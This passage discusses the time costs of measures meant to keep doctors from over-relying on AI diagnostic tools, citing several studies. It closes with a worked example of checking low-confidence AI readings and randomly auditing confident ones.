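The concern about time is easier to accept. If an ophthalmologist sees 60 patients in a day, a 30-second wait for each, like the one in Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, would add half an hour. Written justifications would probably take longer. Bach and colleagues also cite a study by Wang and colleagues of a decision-support system in a rural area, where staff were so busy that they could hardly enter the information it required. Doctors under such pressure might write the same few words for every patient, which would take time without making them think.

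Some remedies may take less time than doctors expect. Bach and colleagues report that in a study by Fogliato and colleagues, veterinary radiologists took no longer when they had to record their own answers before seeing the AI's. A radiologist has to examine the image anyway, so recording an answer first mostly changes the order of the work, whereas explaining a decision or arguing against it adds work. Recording an answer first is therefore more practical in a busy clinic, provided that doctors remain willing to change their answers.

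A hospital could also reserve the extra steps for difficult cases. The ophthalmologists thought that both the AI and the remedies would be more useful for these, and Buçinca and colleagues suggest using forcing designs only where they are likely to improve the decision. Suppose an AI reads 1,000 images and gets 50 wrong. Its confidence is low for 100 of the images, including 30 of the ones it got wrong. Spending one minute checking each of those 100 images would take 100 minutes, instead of 1,000 minutes for all 1,000, and would include 60% of the errors.

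The other 20 errors would be among the 900 readings that the AI was confident about, and doctors might assume that a reading without a prompt was correct. Checking a random 45 of those 900 images would catch only about one of the errors on average. But it would take 45 minutes, and repeating it for each new batch of images would let the hospital estimate how many errors were getting through among the readings the AI was confident about.
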